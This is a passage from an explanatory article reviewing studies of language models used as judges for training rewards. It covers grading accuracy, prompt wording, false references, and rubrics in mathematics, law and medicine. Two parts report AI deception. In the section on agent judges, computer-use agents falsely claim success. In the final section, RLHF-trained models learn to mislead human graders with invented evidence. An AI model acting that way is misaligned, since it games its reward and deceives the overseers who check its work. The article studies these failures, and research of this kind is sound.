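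The other half of their argument, that knowing the answer doesn't guarantee a sound verdict, is more convincing. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when grading wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often work out their own solution before grading, but the MMLU Pro scores suggest that a judge doesn't always reach the right solution again, or doesn't act on it when the answer it is grading is well written.

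Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because the researchers warn that a judge may reject a correct answer merely because it conflicts with the judge's own wrong answer. On MMLU Pro, the method improved grading only for judges that could answer more than half the questions, and the researchers expect the threshold to differ elsewhere.

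This matches the pattern in the table above. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on the questions it could answer. On the questions it could not answer, its kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.14, although that drop is within the margin of error. A judge's own answer adds no outside information. It makes the judge more consistent, which helps only when the answer is right.

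Together, the two studies support a moderate version of the exam comparison. Judges grade much less reliably when they can't answer the question, but their verdicts aren't always worthless. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.28 without a reference is low but clearly above zero. In training, t − f would then shrink as the questions exceeded the judge's ability, but it wouldn't drop to zero at the first question the judge couldn't answer.

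### Would newer judges do better?

The judges in both studies date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current models can answer far more of these questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested somewhat newer models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examining committee expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the exam work, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. This result is consistent with the exam comparison but supports it only weakly, because a gap in overall marks doesn't show whether the grader failed on the questions it couldn't answer.

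Better models can answer more questions, but the older results don't settle whether they also grade better on the questions they still can't answer. Testing this would require questions that current models get wrong, along with reliable reference answers. Such answers are hard to get, as the many faulty ones in Humanity's Last Exam show.

### Judging research proposals

Some fields have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. No calculation can show which of two proposals is better, and carrying out both could take months, so the benchmark uses the preferences of experienced researchers as its standard.

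Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions, many derived from proposals by people. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To estimate how often people agree, Baig, Joren and Benton compared each pair's preferences with the other pair's scores. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, barely better than chance. Afterwards, it was 68% for preferences the researchers held with strong confidence.

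The final benchmark keeps only confident preferences between proposals whose scores differ by at least two points. It contains 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of these pairs, and agreement on those was 83%.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. If both proposals are equally likely to be the preferred one, 60% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.2, compared with 0.54 for the human figure of 77%. Fable 5's verdicts were therefore about as informative as those GPT-4o gave without a reference on finance questions it couldn't answer.

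With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so even the 60% may be partly luck. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, even though a proposal that fits the question closely can still be a poor use of a researcher's time.

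A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that this was too little and that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time and better tools might raise both scores.

The standard may also be wrong. A model that judged proposals better than the researchers did would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, just as a policy loses points under strict grading when it improves on the reference. But this is unlikely to explain scores so close to chance, because the benchmark keeps only the pairs in which one proposal had a clear lead.

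Models can already write research proposals, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for the benchmark. If a developer trained a policy to write such proposals using one of the tested models as a reference-free judge, the reward would carry little information about what experts value.

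## Do judges follow an instruction to be strict or lenient?

Developers usually try to make a judge more lenient by adding a sentence to its prompt, like the one in *Olmo 3* that allows valid variations of the reference answer. They want this sentence to raise t, the share of correct non-matching answers that the judge accepts, without raising f, the share of wrong answers it accepts. In experiments with lenient and harsh wording, the effect varied greatly from judge to judge. Some judges also depart from the reference without being asked.

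### Lenient and strict personas

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. The judges saw the correct answer and were told to compare only the final answer with it. For five judges, the study added a persona, a short description of a role, before these instructions. The lenient persona was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit and doesn't heavily penalise minor errors. The strict one was a critical academic reviewer who lowers the score when in doubt. With each persona, each of the five judges graded 64,824 answers twice, once in a single word and once after written reasoning.

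The lenient persona cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's one-word verdicts from 86.8% to 76.6%. Laddha and colleagues found that the model began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, as if asked whether the student had made a reasonable attempt. Just under a third of the solutions it graded were wrong, so if the extra errors were all false accepts, the persona raised the false-accept rate by about 32 percentage points.

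Every question had one right answer, so leniency could only make grading less accurate, and judges did best to ignore the persona. The two strongest judges nearly ignored it: Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 89.4%, and Phi-4's from 89.6% to 89.3%.

The strict persona hurt Phi-4-mini most. The model's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned before answering, because its reasoning led it to reject correct answers. Its accuracy fell only 1.4 points when it gave one-word verdicts. Both personas improved the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts, from 87.6% to 89.7% with the lenient persona and 89.0% with the strict one. Since opposite instructions both helped, they probably did more than make the judge more or less lenient.

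The strong judges' stability should reassure developers who worry that stray wording in a prompt will change the grades. But it is weak evidence about how those judges would handle tolerant grading, because a judge that ignores a lenient persona on questions with one right answer might also ignore it when a different answer deserves credit.

### The same wording on two exams

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), by Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, tested models on real student work for which partial credit was appropriate. Two people had graded each of 570 students on a computer vision exam worth 35 points. The models received the questions, the grading rubric, a reference solution and the student's code. The neutral prompt described the model as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. The strict prompt called it harsh and added two rules: give incomplete or faulty work the lowest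 defensible score, and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

The researchers measured a model's error as the average distance between its total and the mean of the two human totals. The human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. With the strict prompt, 14 of the 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average error of 8 points or more. None of them reached that level with the neutral prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave students an average of 0.00 points. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

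Commercial models changed much less. The table shows their average errors on this exam and on a machine learning exam, which 1,038 students took. The second exam was worth about 65 points, and its human graders differed by 5.13 points on average.

| Model | Vision exam, neutral | Vision exam, strict | Machine learning exam, neutral | Machine learning exam, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
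| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 4.30 | 5.11 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |

Habibullah and colleagues varied the strict prompt on a few of the open models to find out which words made the grading worse. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" while keeping the two rules made little difference, and Mistral Small still gave almost no points. Keeping "harsh" without the rules moved the average error by less than two points. The rule against partial credit contradicts the rubric, which prescribes it. In two runs that the researchers annotated by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero had a written explanation listing points the student had earned, but a policy trained with such a judge would receive only the zero.

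Lenient wording made GPT-5.4 more accurate on the vision exam but less accurate on the machine learning exam. With the neutral prompt, it gave vision students 4.45 points too few on average, and a lenient prompt reduced its average error from 4.69 to 2.69. On the machine learning exam, the lenient prompt made it give 7.94 points too many, and its error rose from 4.30 to 8.30. Flash-Lite's error on that exam rose from 7.53 to 17.86. Strict wording happened to improve seven of the open models on the machine learning exam, where most of them had been too generous.

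These gains came largely from one bias cancelling another. They would help little in training, where subtracting the group's average removes any shift that all the answers share. The average error also doesn't measure whether better answers still score higher than worse ones. But if a judge only accepts or rejects, even a uniform shift changes the verdicts on answers near the cutoff.

Habibullah and colleagues largely removed the sensitivity to harsh prompts by fine-tuning five small open models on about 3,900 graded examples from the two exams. Afterwards, three harsh prompts changed the average error by at most 0.32 points, compared with up to 20 points before. A developer who does this gets a more dependable judge but loses most of the ability to make it stricter or more lenient through the prompt.

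### Why a threshold is a different control

Yue and Vance tested strict wording more directly. Their judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% of the answers from one untrained model and 80% from another. When they told it to say yes only if an answer was fully correct and it was certain of this, it still accepted 68% and 76%. The share of correct answers it rejected rose slightly, from 8.9% to 10.4% for one model and from 11.2% to 12.6% for the other.

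Raising the acceptance threshold had a far larger effect. The next table shows how the same judge, with its standard prompt, graded Llama 3.1 8B's answers to popular factual questions. About 83% of these answers were correct.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | False-reject rate | False-accept rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 13% | 49% | 38 points |
| 0.80 | 64% | 26% | 18% | 56 points |
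| 0.94 | 49% | 42% | 6% | 52 points |
| 0.98 | 37% | 56% | 2% | 42 points |

A threshold doesn't change the judge's ranking of the answers, so its effect is predictable, and a developer can measure the resulting errors on a sample of answers with known grades. Here, discrimination was highest at a threshold of about 0.80. A new instruction changes the judge's probabilities, so it may reorder the answers or, as with Qwen3-4B, have effects that don't match its wording.

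But only an instruction, not a threshold, can tell the judge to credit an answer that differs from the reference. A lower threshold would also accept the flawed two-weighing coin procedure if the judge found it about as convincing as the correct one. Yue and Vance also trained models with these thresholds, and a strict one had drawbacks that did not show up in overall accuracy.

### Judges that overrule the reference

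Strict grading assumes that the judge will defer to the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 judges by replacing the correct references for factual questions from four datasets with wrong ones. For example, on the question of who won the best goalkeeper award at the 2006 football World Cup, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Joyce John II, a random name from the same dataset, or Jens Lehmann, a plausible mistake. The judges then graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A verdict counted as right if it followed the reference shown to the judge.

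Randomly replacing the reference answers for a set of science questions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. The table separates the two ways judges departed from a false reference.

| Judge | Accepted answers that matched the false reference | Rejected true answers that conflicted with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 94% | 75% |
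| GPT-5 | 99% | 92% |

GPT-4o mostly rejected both answers, the false one because it was false and the true one because it contradicted the reference. Qwen2.5-72B often accepted the true answer, in effect grading leniently without being told to. GPT-5 followed the reference almost every time.

Lee and colleagues traced these departures to the judges' prior knowledge. When the replacement reference was the judge's own answer, accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. Judges departed from a false reference more often when it named a famous person than an obscure one, and more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. Larger models did not consistently follow the reference more closely than smaller ones.

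Prompting helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to grade solely by the reference and set aside outside knowledge narrowed the drop in accuracy from 48.7 to 34.1 points on the science questions with random replacements. Adding worked examples made no real difference, and asking for written reasoning widened the drop to 66.2 points. In one case, the reference and the answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, that the enemy was Shere Khan, and that the answer was therefore incorrect. With plausible replacements, asking for reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

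Lee and colleagues treat all such departures as failures, with good reason. A fact may have changed since the judge was trained or may differ between regions, or a dataset may deliberately ask about an imaginary world. In these cases the reference holds information that the judge lacks. A judge that overrules it loses the help that correct references gave judges in the experiments by Krumdick and colleagues.

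When the reference is wrong, a developer should want the judge to overrule it. A judge that rejects "Bing Russell" keeps the policy from learning the error, and one that accepts "Shere Khan" rewards a correct answer. GPT-5 would reward the error because it defers to the reference. Overruling improves the reward only if the judge is right more often than the reference when the two disagree.

The experiment doesn't measure how often that is, because its references were deliberately false. It suggests that judges are a weak safeguard against realistic mistakes in answer keys. Most judges departed less from plausible false references than from random ones, and the errors in real answer keys are usually plausible. On general knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 27% of the answers that matched a random false reference but 71% of those that matched a plausible one.

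### Where unrequested leniency goes

Judges also tend to be lenient when they have no reference to overrule. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by operating websites and applications. Annotators labelled 57% of 1,019 runs as failures and the rest as successes. The 27 judges read the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots. Their prompt contained a strict rule to fail any run in which the agent had not obtained or checked its answer on the computer, even if the answer was correct.

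The judges still accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all errors and was every judge's most common error. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of successful runs and 54% of failed ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, accepted 91% of successful runs and 11% of failed ones. A few models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, leaned towards rejection.

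Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5–7%, no more than the random variation between repeated gradings. Judges were 7.2 points less accurate without the account, but a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success can mislead a judge that relies on it. On 284 especially hard runs, many with such false claims, GPT-4o accepted 83% of the failures and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 30%.

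Judges still lean toward accepting answers when they have a correct reference. Among the three best judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, 60–65% of the errors were false accepts, even though there were fewer wrong answers than correct ones. That works out to judges accepting roughly 20% of wrong answers and rejecting roughly 6% of correct ones.

Training can reduce a judge's leniency. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on nearly 100,000 judgments on which several strong judges agreed, then used reinforcement learning on false claims of success. The model's false-accept rate fell from 40% to 14%, while the share of successful runs it accepted fell from 99% to 87%. The gap between these rates grew from 59 to 73 points, so the judge had become better at telling successful runs from failed ones as well as stricter.

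None of these experiments singled out answers that improve on a correct reference, so they don't show how much a tolerant instruction raises t. They do show that it can sharply raise f in weaker judges, which accept more wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Strong judges avoid this, mostly because they barely respond to the wording. A tolerant instruction therefore helps deserving answers only as far as the judge can already recognise them, and it doesn't reliably improve that ability.

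## Which way of grading comes closest to the truth?

Researchers can compare ways of grading without training a policy by having the same judge grade a fixed set of human-labeled answers with different material in its prompt. The answers haven't adapted to the judge, so the results describe its accuracy at the start of training at best. No method is best on every task. A reference answer helps most when a question has one right answer, and it can make grading less accurate when a task has many good ones.

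In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found both effects with one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge had to tell 500 correct answers to factual questions from 500 invented ones. It also had to identify which of 632 sentences from news summaries contained factual errors, and about half of them did. The judge saw only a reference, only the source of the facts, both, or neither. The source was a passage with the relevant knowledge for the questions and the news article for the summaries.

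The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the judge's discrimination, so 0.919 corresponds to 84 points.

| What the judge also saw | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 |
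| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference and source | 0.903 | 0.618 |

### Questions with one right answer

The reference worked best on the factual questions because it contained the only acceptable answer. Kumar and colleagues warn that part of this advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge can accept it without knowing the subject. The judge rejected only 4.4% of the correct answers with the reference, against about 15% with the source. The researchers consider the invented answers a fairer test. The judge caught 88.2% of those with the reference and 85.0% with the source, a small lead. This was an exploratory run with a single judge, though two repeats gave nearly the same scores.

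With neither aid, the judge rejected 54% of the correct answers. When the researchers hid the question as well, it rejected only 20%, and its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. They suspect that seeing the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer, which worked like a faulty reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

Other studies report the opposite error. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges without a reference give wrong answers too much credit, as cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026). In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings varied between runs, and they bunched near the top of the scale because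 most responses look strong in isolation. The instructions may explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a list of defects to look for, which may have encouraged it to find fault, while the 12 judges gave overall ratings.

Even a question with one right answer can have an incomplete reference, for instance when a list of accepted answers omits a valid name or is out of date. Feng and colleagues studied EVOUNA, a collection of five systems' answers to factual questions, labelled correct or incorrect based on agreement with the references. Annotators who looked up the facts without seeing the references disagreed with many of these labels. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct are wrong.

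These gaps also affect judges that see only the references. The most accurate of them gave wrong answers an average score of 0.03 but correct answers only 0.80. Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts any answer that matches the references. If there is no match, it consults a short note on the facts, which a language model writes after searching Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so a persuasive answer can't steer the grader towards favourable evidence. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the grader relies on its own knowledge.

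This grader scored correct answers 0.92 on average and wrong ones 0.07, which raised discrimination from about 78 to about 85 points. Its false accepts increased, but its false rejects fell by more. The note accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and when the researchers removed it, the grader still beat every judge that saw only the references. The questions cover general knowledge, so the judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could probably answer many of them without help.

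However, the best reference-only judge was more accurate than the new grader on answers that already had a "correct" label. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, the new grader's average error was no lower than that of the reference-only judges. It also costs about four times as much per answer.

### Tasks with many good answers

In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a correct reference summary misled the judge because two accurate summaries of the same article can cover different points. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that contained an error, was 54% when the judge saw neither the article nor a reference, 74% with the article alone, and 58% with both the article and a human-written reference summary. Adding the reference removed 82% of the precision gained from the article.

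When the judge saw both the article and the reference, it found most of the errors, a few more than with the article alone. But it also flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%. It seemed to treat a sentence as unsupported if it was true to the article but missing from the reference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a judge finds it easier to compare two short texts than to search an article, and so relies on the reference even when it has better evidence. They didn't test this explanation, and the result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries. They also kept the instructions the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different prompt would have prevented the extra false alarms.

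Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the judges' instructions in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They asked 11 open-weight judges to choose the better of two responses to the same request, using 1,385 pairs from five datasets with human preferences. The requests included conversation, summarisation and rewriting. GPT-4o wrote the references.

Without a reference, the judges agreed with people on 73.7% of the pairs. With two older prompts that included a reference but little guidance on using it, agreement was 74.0% and 74.8%. It was 77.7% with a prompt to pick the response closer to the reference, and 79.1% with a prompt to use the reference as a guide to what a good response looks like.

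These results conflict less with those for the news summaries than they appear to. A judge that compares two responses can penalise both for differing from the reference, and the penalties may partly cancel. They can't cancel when a judge checks one sentence at a time. On the summarisation dataset, the guide prompt raised agreement from 71.0% to 74.5%.

The guide prompt is also less tolerant than it sounds. Like the matching prompt, it instructs judges to discourage extraneous content beyond the reference and to consider how closely each response matches. A response with a correct and useful addition could lose points under either prompt. The 1.4-percentage-point gap between them is therefore weak evidence for tolerant grading.

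The references helped weak judges most. Mistral 7B's agreement rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written, its agreement rose from 86.8% to 87.6% with the guide prompt and fell to 84.6% with the matching prompt. References by Tulu 2 7B, a much weaker model, made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 70B's agreement. These results fit Krumdick and colleagues' finding that a reference helps by supplying an answer the judge lacks.

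Shi and colleagues also report that human-edited references raised GPT-4o's score from 86.8% to 88.4% when it judged a set of deliberately misleading responses. But people had edited only 23 references, all from cases GPT-4o had previously misjudged, so its score could hardly fall.

The researchers then used the guide prompt in training. They first trained two models of seven to eight billion parameters to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers. Each model then wrote five answers to each of 60,000 requests, judged its own answers in pairs, and trained on the best and worst. The table shows the models' scores on two chat benchmarks, where another language model compares their answers with GPT-4's.

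| Policy and benchmark | Judge without a reference | Judge with a reference as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 71.8 | 74.1 |

The reference helped in all four comparisons. But the scores come from language models, so they measure what those models prefer, which may differ from what is correct. The trained models also stayed well below DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references and scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the references would limit a policy that had become as good as DeepSeek-V3.

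### Proofs and marking schemes

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, but a problem can have several valid proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7. Six AI judges then graded the proofs with no aid, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, and with both. A marking scheme lists the steps that earn points and the errors that lose them. The table shows the average gap between each judge's scores and the experts' scores.

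| Judge | No aid | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. Adding the solution to the scheme reduced the error only for o3, though the margins of error for the last two columns overlap for all six judges.

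Part of the scheme's advantage comes from the experts having used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its accuracy fell. The experts had instructions to credit valid approaches that a scheme didn't include, but the judges could still learn a good deal from the scheme about how the experts would award points.

Without any aid, all six judges were too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. Raising every grade by the same amount would not affect training, but the excess was uneven. Unaided, o3 overrated the weakest proofs by 1.7 points and gave the strongest ones 0.8 points less than it did with both aids, which narrowed the gap between the grades of good and bad proofs.

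Ma and colleagues also compared flexible and strict instructions for three judges that had both aids. The flexible instructions allowed the judge to give a valid alternative step the same points as the step in the scheme, while the strict ones required it to penalise any deviation. The next table shows the average error and Kendall's tau, which measures how well the judge's ranking of proofs of the same problem matches the experts' ranking. A tau of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

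| Judge | Error, flexible | Error, strict | Ranking, flexible | Ranking, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

All three judges ranked the proofs better with flexible instructions, and ranking matters more in training than scoring error does. The researchers conclude that only the strongest judge should have flexible instructions, because strict ones lowered the other two judges' errors. But the strict instructions did this largely by offsetting those judges' generosity. The ranking result is some of the most direct evidence for tolerance, though it is weak because the differences are small and each problem had only three proofs to rank.

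A finer scale can also matter more than extra information. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and different judges each picked the best proof for each problem. The experts gave an average of 2.48 points to the proofs picked by a judge that only accepted or rejected, and 4.14 to those picked by a judge that scored from 0 to 7, used both aids and took the median of five gradings. Picking the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62.

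Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested newer judges on 48 solutions to six problems. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, no judge exceeded 0.53. With both, every judge stayed below 0.70, while two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Some smaller judges, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without these aids, because they often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content.

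Ospanov and colleagues made their test solutions by planting errors in correct reference solutions, so their study can't show how a judge treats a solution that takes a different route from the reference. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), which used real coursework, a language model sometimes gave students lower marks because their approach differed from the instructor's solution. The model agreed with graduate teaching assistants on 67% of ratings of solution quality, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 87%.

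### Law and medicine

German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it departs from the model solution. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews how well automatic graders of legal answers meet this and other requirements. It finds that task-specific criteria do the most to bring an AI judge's grades closer to human ones.

In one study that Nagl covers, GPT-5 graded German law exams with and without a sample solution and a grading scheme. With both aids, its agreement with the human graders, measured by the same kind of weighted kappa, rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution. But the study had only 87 scripts, and the same aids made GPT-5.1 less accurate.

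A reference solution can still narrow what a judge accepts. On another set of German cases, the scores of a judge given a reference solution and ten general criteria correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders. The judge disagreed with them most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from the reference's.

Task-specific criteria don't always expose serious errors either. In the Polish procurement exam mentioned earlier, an AI judge had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee failed all three with 8 to 37 points.

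Comparing answers directly may work better than scoring them against criteria. When practising attorneys judged legal work of three quality levels, their pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 with the true order, and their scores on a list of criteria at 0.15. A GPT-5.4 judge's pairwise choices correlated at 0.38 with the attorneys' orderings, and its criteria scores at 0.20. The researchers had created the quality levels by prompting a model, so the differences may have been easier to see in the answers as a whole than differences between real answers would be.

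Gunjal and colleagues compared direct, reference-based and criterion-based scoring in medicine, mostly by how well models performed after training. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with different judges and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The model trained on direct scores, with no reference, reached 23.9%, while the one trained on scores based on a reference answer reached 31.7%. The best result, 35.9%, came from rubrics (lists of criteria for each question) that a language model wrote with the help of reference answers. Rubrics that a model wrote without references gave 32.0%, about the same as showing the judge a reference directly.

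HealthBench grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, so it may favour policies trained on similar criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tested judges on fixed pairs, each containing an approved answer and an altered version of it. Rubrics improved the choices of judges of every size, especially small ones, and worked better when the rubric's author had seen a reference answer. No judge in this test saw the reference itself.

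Whether a rubric leaves room for better answers depends on what it rewards. On the coin question, a criterion that requires halving the pile would penalise the two-weighing procedure. Criteria that require finding the heavy coin in every case, with as few weighings as possible, would reward it if the judge can follow the steps. Nagl recommends criteria that credit arguments instead of results, and separate paths for alternative solutions. Under this proposal, if an answer takes a path that the rubric's author didn't foresee, the judge would pass it to a human examiner.

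How well a rubric works also depends on the material used to write it, and more material isn't always better. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compared five automatic ways to grade answers to detective cases. The method closest to human graders used an AI-written rubric based on the question, a model answer and marking examples, but not the full case solution.

### Answers better than the reference

None of these studies isolates answers that improve on a correct reference. Feng and colleagues come closest. In their development data, 26 answers were factually correct but labeled incorrect based on the references. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. These scores are a rough measure of t, the share of correct non-matching answers that a judge accepts. But these answers are merely correct, and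 a short factual answer leaves little room for improvement.

Nagl found no study in law that had tested an automatic grader on defensible alternative solutions. Some of the chat responses and proofs may be better than the reference, but the researchers don't report results for those separately. To measure both t and f where tolerant grading is supposed to help, a test would need answers that experts prefer to a correct reference, along with wrong answers that differ from it just as much.

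The table lists the method that came closest to human labels on each task. For medicine, it shows the policy's score after training instead.

| Task | Best method | Size of the difference | What the study didn't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, complete references | Reference answer | Balanced accuracy of 0.919, against 0.852 with the source and 0.645 with neither | Correct answers that differ from the reference |
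| Factual questions, incomplete references | Reference first, then retrieved facts | Discrimination of 85 points, against 78 for the best judge with references only | Long answers and specialist subjects |
| News summaries | Source article without a reference | Balanced accuracy of 0.769, against 0.618 with both | Other instructions for using the reference |
| Choice between two chat responses | Reference as a guide | 79.1% agreement, against 77.7% for matching and 73.7% without a reference | A prompt that welcomes good content beyond the reference |
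| Competition proofs | Marking scheme, plus the reference solution for o3 | With the scheme alone, errors 0.3 to 1.4 points smaller than with the solution alone | Valid proofs by other routes as a separate group |
| German law exams | Grading scheme and sample solution, for GPT-5 | Weighted kappa up by 0.29 in criminal law and 0.33 in public law | Defensible alternative solutions |
| Medical conversations | Rubric written with a reference | 35.9% after training, against 31.7% with a reference and 23.9% with direct scores | Rubric against reference on fixed answers |

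## Does training against a reference-free judge make answers more correct or only more convincing?

Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers can't show whether training against it makes answers more correct, because training in effect searches for answers the judge accepts, which can be wrong or correct.

A judge's low false-accept rate may not last through training, even if the judge itself doesn't change. In an invented example, a judge of coin procedures accepts 5% of ordinary wrong procedures but 90% of wrong ones that open with a confident counting argument. If 2% of the wrong procedures open with such an argument, the judge's false-accept rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 7%. If training raises that share to 80%, the rate becomes 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 90%, or 73%.

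The same search also favours correct procedures, since the judge accepts most of those too. The reward therefore rises whether the answers become more correct, more persuasive or both. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a test of correctness that is held out from both the judge and the policy.

### An early warning from human graders

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this question with human graders. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic rewards that imitated human approval. The graders then had three minutes to check an answer about a story or ten minutes to check a program.

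Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 9 percentage points for the story answers and 14 points for the programs, but barely changed correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one story experiment, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

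The ICLR Blogposts critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* argues that the story experiments had a serious flaw. The model that supplied the reward never saw the story, and the policy saw only the beginning, which didn't contain enough information to answer 86–88% of the questions. Training could therefore do little except make answers sound more persuasive.

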